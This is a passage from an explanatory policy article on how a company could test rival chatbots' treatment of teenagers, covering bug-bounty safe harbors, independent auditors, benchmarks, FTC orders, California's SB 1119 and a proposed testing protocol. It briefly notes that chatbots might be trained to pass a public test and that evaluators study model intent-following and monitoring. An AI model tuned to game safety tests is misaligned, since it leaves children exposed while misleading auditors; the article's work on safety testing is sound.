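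It is unclear which chatbot companies have adopted the framework. HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer, but a customer can use its services without adopting the AI safe harbor. OpenAI receives bounty reports through Bugcrowd, a competing platform, and Google runs its own program, so their chatbots, the two most popular in Cannes, may be outside the framework.

HackerOne's guidance neither mentions nor excludes competitors. Its definition of good-faith security research requires that the results primarily promote the safety of the "class" of services to which the tested system belongs, or of the people who use them. Meta could argue that ChatGPT and Meta AI belong to the same class, so using ChatGPT's replies to make Meta AI safer would count. If the definition for AI research uses the same wording, this argument is stronger than the one Meta would have under a rule limited to ChatGPT's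 safety.

But the safe harbor is for people who disclose what they find, and Meta told the three companies nothing. HackerOne also holds that a company shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith, and that it can't withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to accepted research practice. A secret project that didn't report the failures it found would be hard to defend by that standard.

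### Independent auditors and shared benchmarks

A third party could test all the chatbots so that the companies would not have to trust one another. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document at the White House that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The voluntary pledge covers Meta and two of the companies that Cannes tested, but NPR does not list Character.AI among the signers.

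Under the first agreements, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November as evaluators with deep access to its internal systems. They will study whether OpenAI's models follow their developers' intentions and whether its monitoring works, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. None of the four projects the article describes is about how ChatGPT treats teenagers.

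The companies and evaluators have also argued over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared revealing trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

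The independence of evaluators is another problem. Anthropic chose Accenture, with which it already had a joint business group, as its first evaluator working inside the company. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that such evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

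Tests with child personas avoid much of the dispute over confidential information. An auditor using the ordinary ChatGPT app sees only what a teenager could see, so OpenAI has little it can fairly ask the auditor to remove. Internal access would still help explain a failure, for example by showing whether a filter missed the message or was designed to allow it. The auditor could publish the failure rate and keep the details of the filter confidential.

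A shared benchmark would make auditors' results easier to compare. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute already rates products against eight principles, as the organization's page on Meta AI shows. The institute also plans benchmarks and open-source tests that companies can run on their own models, according to an opinion article in Fair Observer. If every company ran the same tests, Meta could compare its failure rate with ChatGPT's without collecting ChatGPT's replies.

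Companies might train their chatbots to pass a public test, so the institute would have to keep some scenarios secret and replace them regularly. These precautions would matter even more if lawmakers followed another suggestion in the same article, that companies might one day be shielded from liability if regular outside audits confirm that they meet such benchmarks. A company could then pass the test, fail real children in ways the test didn't cover and still escape a lawsuit. A narrower reward, such as a lower penalty for a company that passed and then quickly fixed newly reported failures, would carry less risk.

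### What public authorities can demand

A regulator can get information that a competitor would have to collect through false accounts. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers, both before and after release. The orders went to Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the parent company of Character.AI. The commission used its power to demand written answers for a study without first accusing anyone of breaking the law.

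Meta and the three companies that Cannes tested therefore had to answer the same regulator while Cannes was under way. The orders concerned each company's own chatbots, so it is unclear whether Meta had to mention Cannes. But Meta could have reported any serious failures it found to the commission, which could have compared them with what OpenAI, Google and Character.AI said about their own testing. The public might not have learned the details, since the commission can't publish companies' trade secrets.

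California will require independent child safety audits of companion chatbots under SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It is the first American law to do so, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. The law is named after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI, and OpenAI publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

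The law defines a companion chatbot by its ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. It clearly fits Character.AI and may well cover ChatGPT. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* sets out the main duties for companies that admit children:

- They must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and document how they reduce them.
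- They must let third parties report child safety incidents directly to them.
- An independent auditor must examine the chatbot by 1 January 2029, or before its first release if that is later, and every two years afterwards.
- They must send a summary of each audit to California's attorney general and publish a shorter one.

Most duties other than the audits begin on 1 July 2027. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue don't have to submit or publish audit summaries until 2032, so parents may learn least about the smaller services. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each child affected by an intentional one. A dummy account doesn't belong to a child, so a failure found only through such accounts probably wouldn't bring a penalty by itself, but prosecutors could use it to look for real victims.

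The audits may not include the kind of test that Cannes performed. An August version of California's *SB 1119* defined an audit as a check of the internal controls, processes and systems needed to comply with the law. An auditor could do that by reading policies and inspecting software, without posing as a 13-year-old. According to a legislative analysis, an earlier version would have had the attorney general set independence standards for auditors and create a process for qualified researchers. It is unclear how much of that survived in the final law.

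The incident channel could be useful sooner. The published summaries mention nothing that would prevent a competitor from reporting through it. From 2028 the attorney general must also run a separate channel for complaints. The law requires companies to accept incident reports, but it doesn't require Meta to make them. It is also unclear whether a dangerous answer to a pretend child would count as an incident. California could settle this by stating that both channels accept test results.

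Congress has not filled this gap. According to Fair Observer, the AI LEAD Act would make it easier to hold chatbot companies liable for harmful products, and the Youth AI Privacy Act would fund research and restrict how companies use minors' data. A Senate committee had approved the privacy bill by August 2026. As Fair Observer describes them, neither bill would make a company report a failure it found in a rival's chatbot. Britain's planned scheme for authorized testers is limited to child sexual abuse, so it wouldn't cover most of the Cannes subjects.

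### A protocol for testing a rival

The existing examples and proposals contain enough for a workable set of rules. The two-day limit below adapts the two business days' notice that Common Sense Media gave Meta before publishing its results.

| Rule | Source | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the rival for permission, and keep a record of any refusal | The 2025 exchange, described by Bowman and colleagues | The rival can stall or prepare for the test |
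| Register the purpose, prompts and scoring rules with an outside body | The 2024 safe harbor proposal by Longpre, Kapoor and others | A fixed list misses failures that testers find by adapting |
| Use the API where possible, and as few minors' accounts as the comparison needs | The audit by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy | Even a few false accounts break the terms of service |
| Let workers refuse prompts without losing pay, and offer counseling | The precautions in Kim, Lim and colleagues' study | Some workers will still suffer distress |
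| Keep the replies away from product teams, and delete them on a set date | The draft agreement reported by Mint | Engineers lose examples that could make their own chatbot safer |
| Report life-threatening failures to the rival within two working days, with the failure rate and model version | Longpre and colleagues on what developers need, and Common Sense Media on timing | The tester gives its rival evidence for a lawsuit |
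| Tell a regulator or coordinator if the rival doesn't act | The exceptions in OpenAI's disclosure policy | No agency clearly has the job of handling such reports |
| Publish the failure rates of every chatbot tested, including the tester's own | The reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025 | A company can choose tests that flatter its own product |
| Have an independent auditor check the work | California's audit rule, described by National Law Review | The auditor may depend on the company for money |

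The objection about lawsuits is the most serious, because the risk of being sued discourages testers from warning the operator, the step that would protect children soonest. The companies could remove this objection by promising not to sue a competitor, or close its accounts, over a test that followed the other rules. Meta, OpenAI and Google have already signed a common pledge on outside evaluation, so they could add this promise without waiting for Congress. Until they do, a tester can ask a coordinator or a law firm to pass on the warning anonymously. The operator would get less information, but it would still learn which question its chatbot had answered dangerously and how often.
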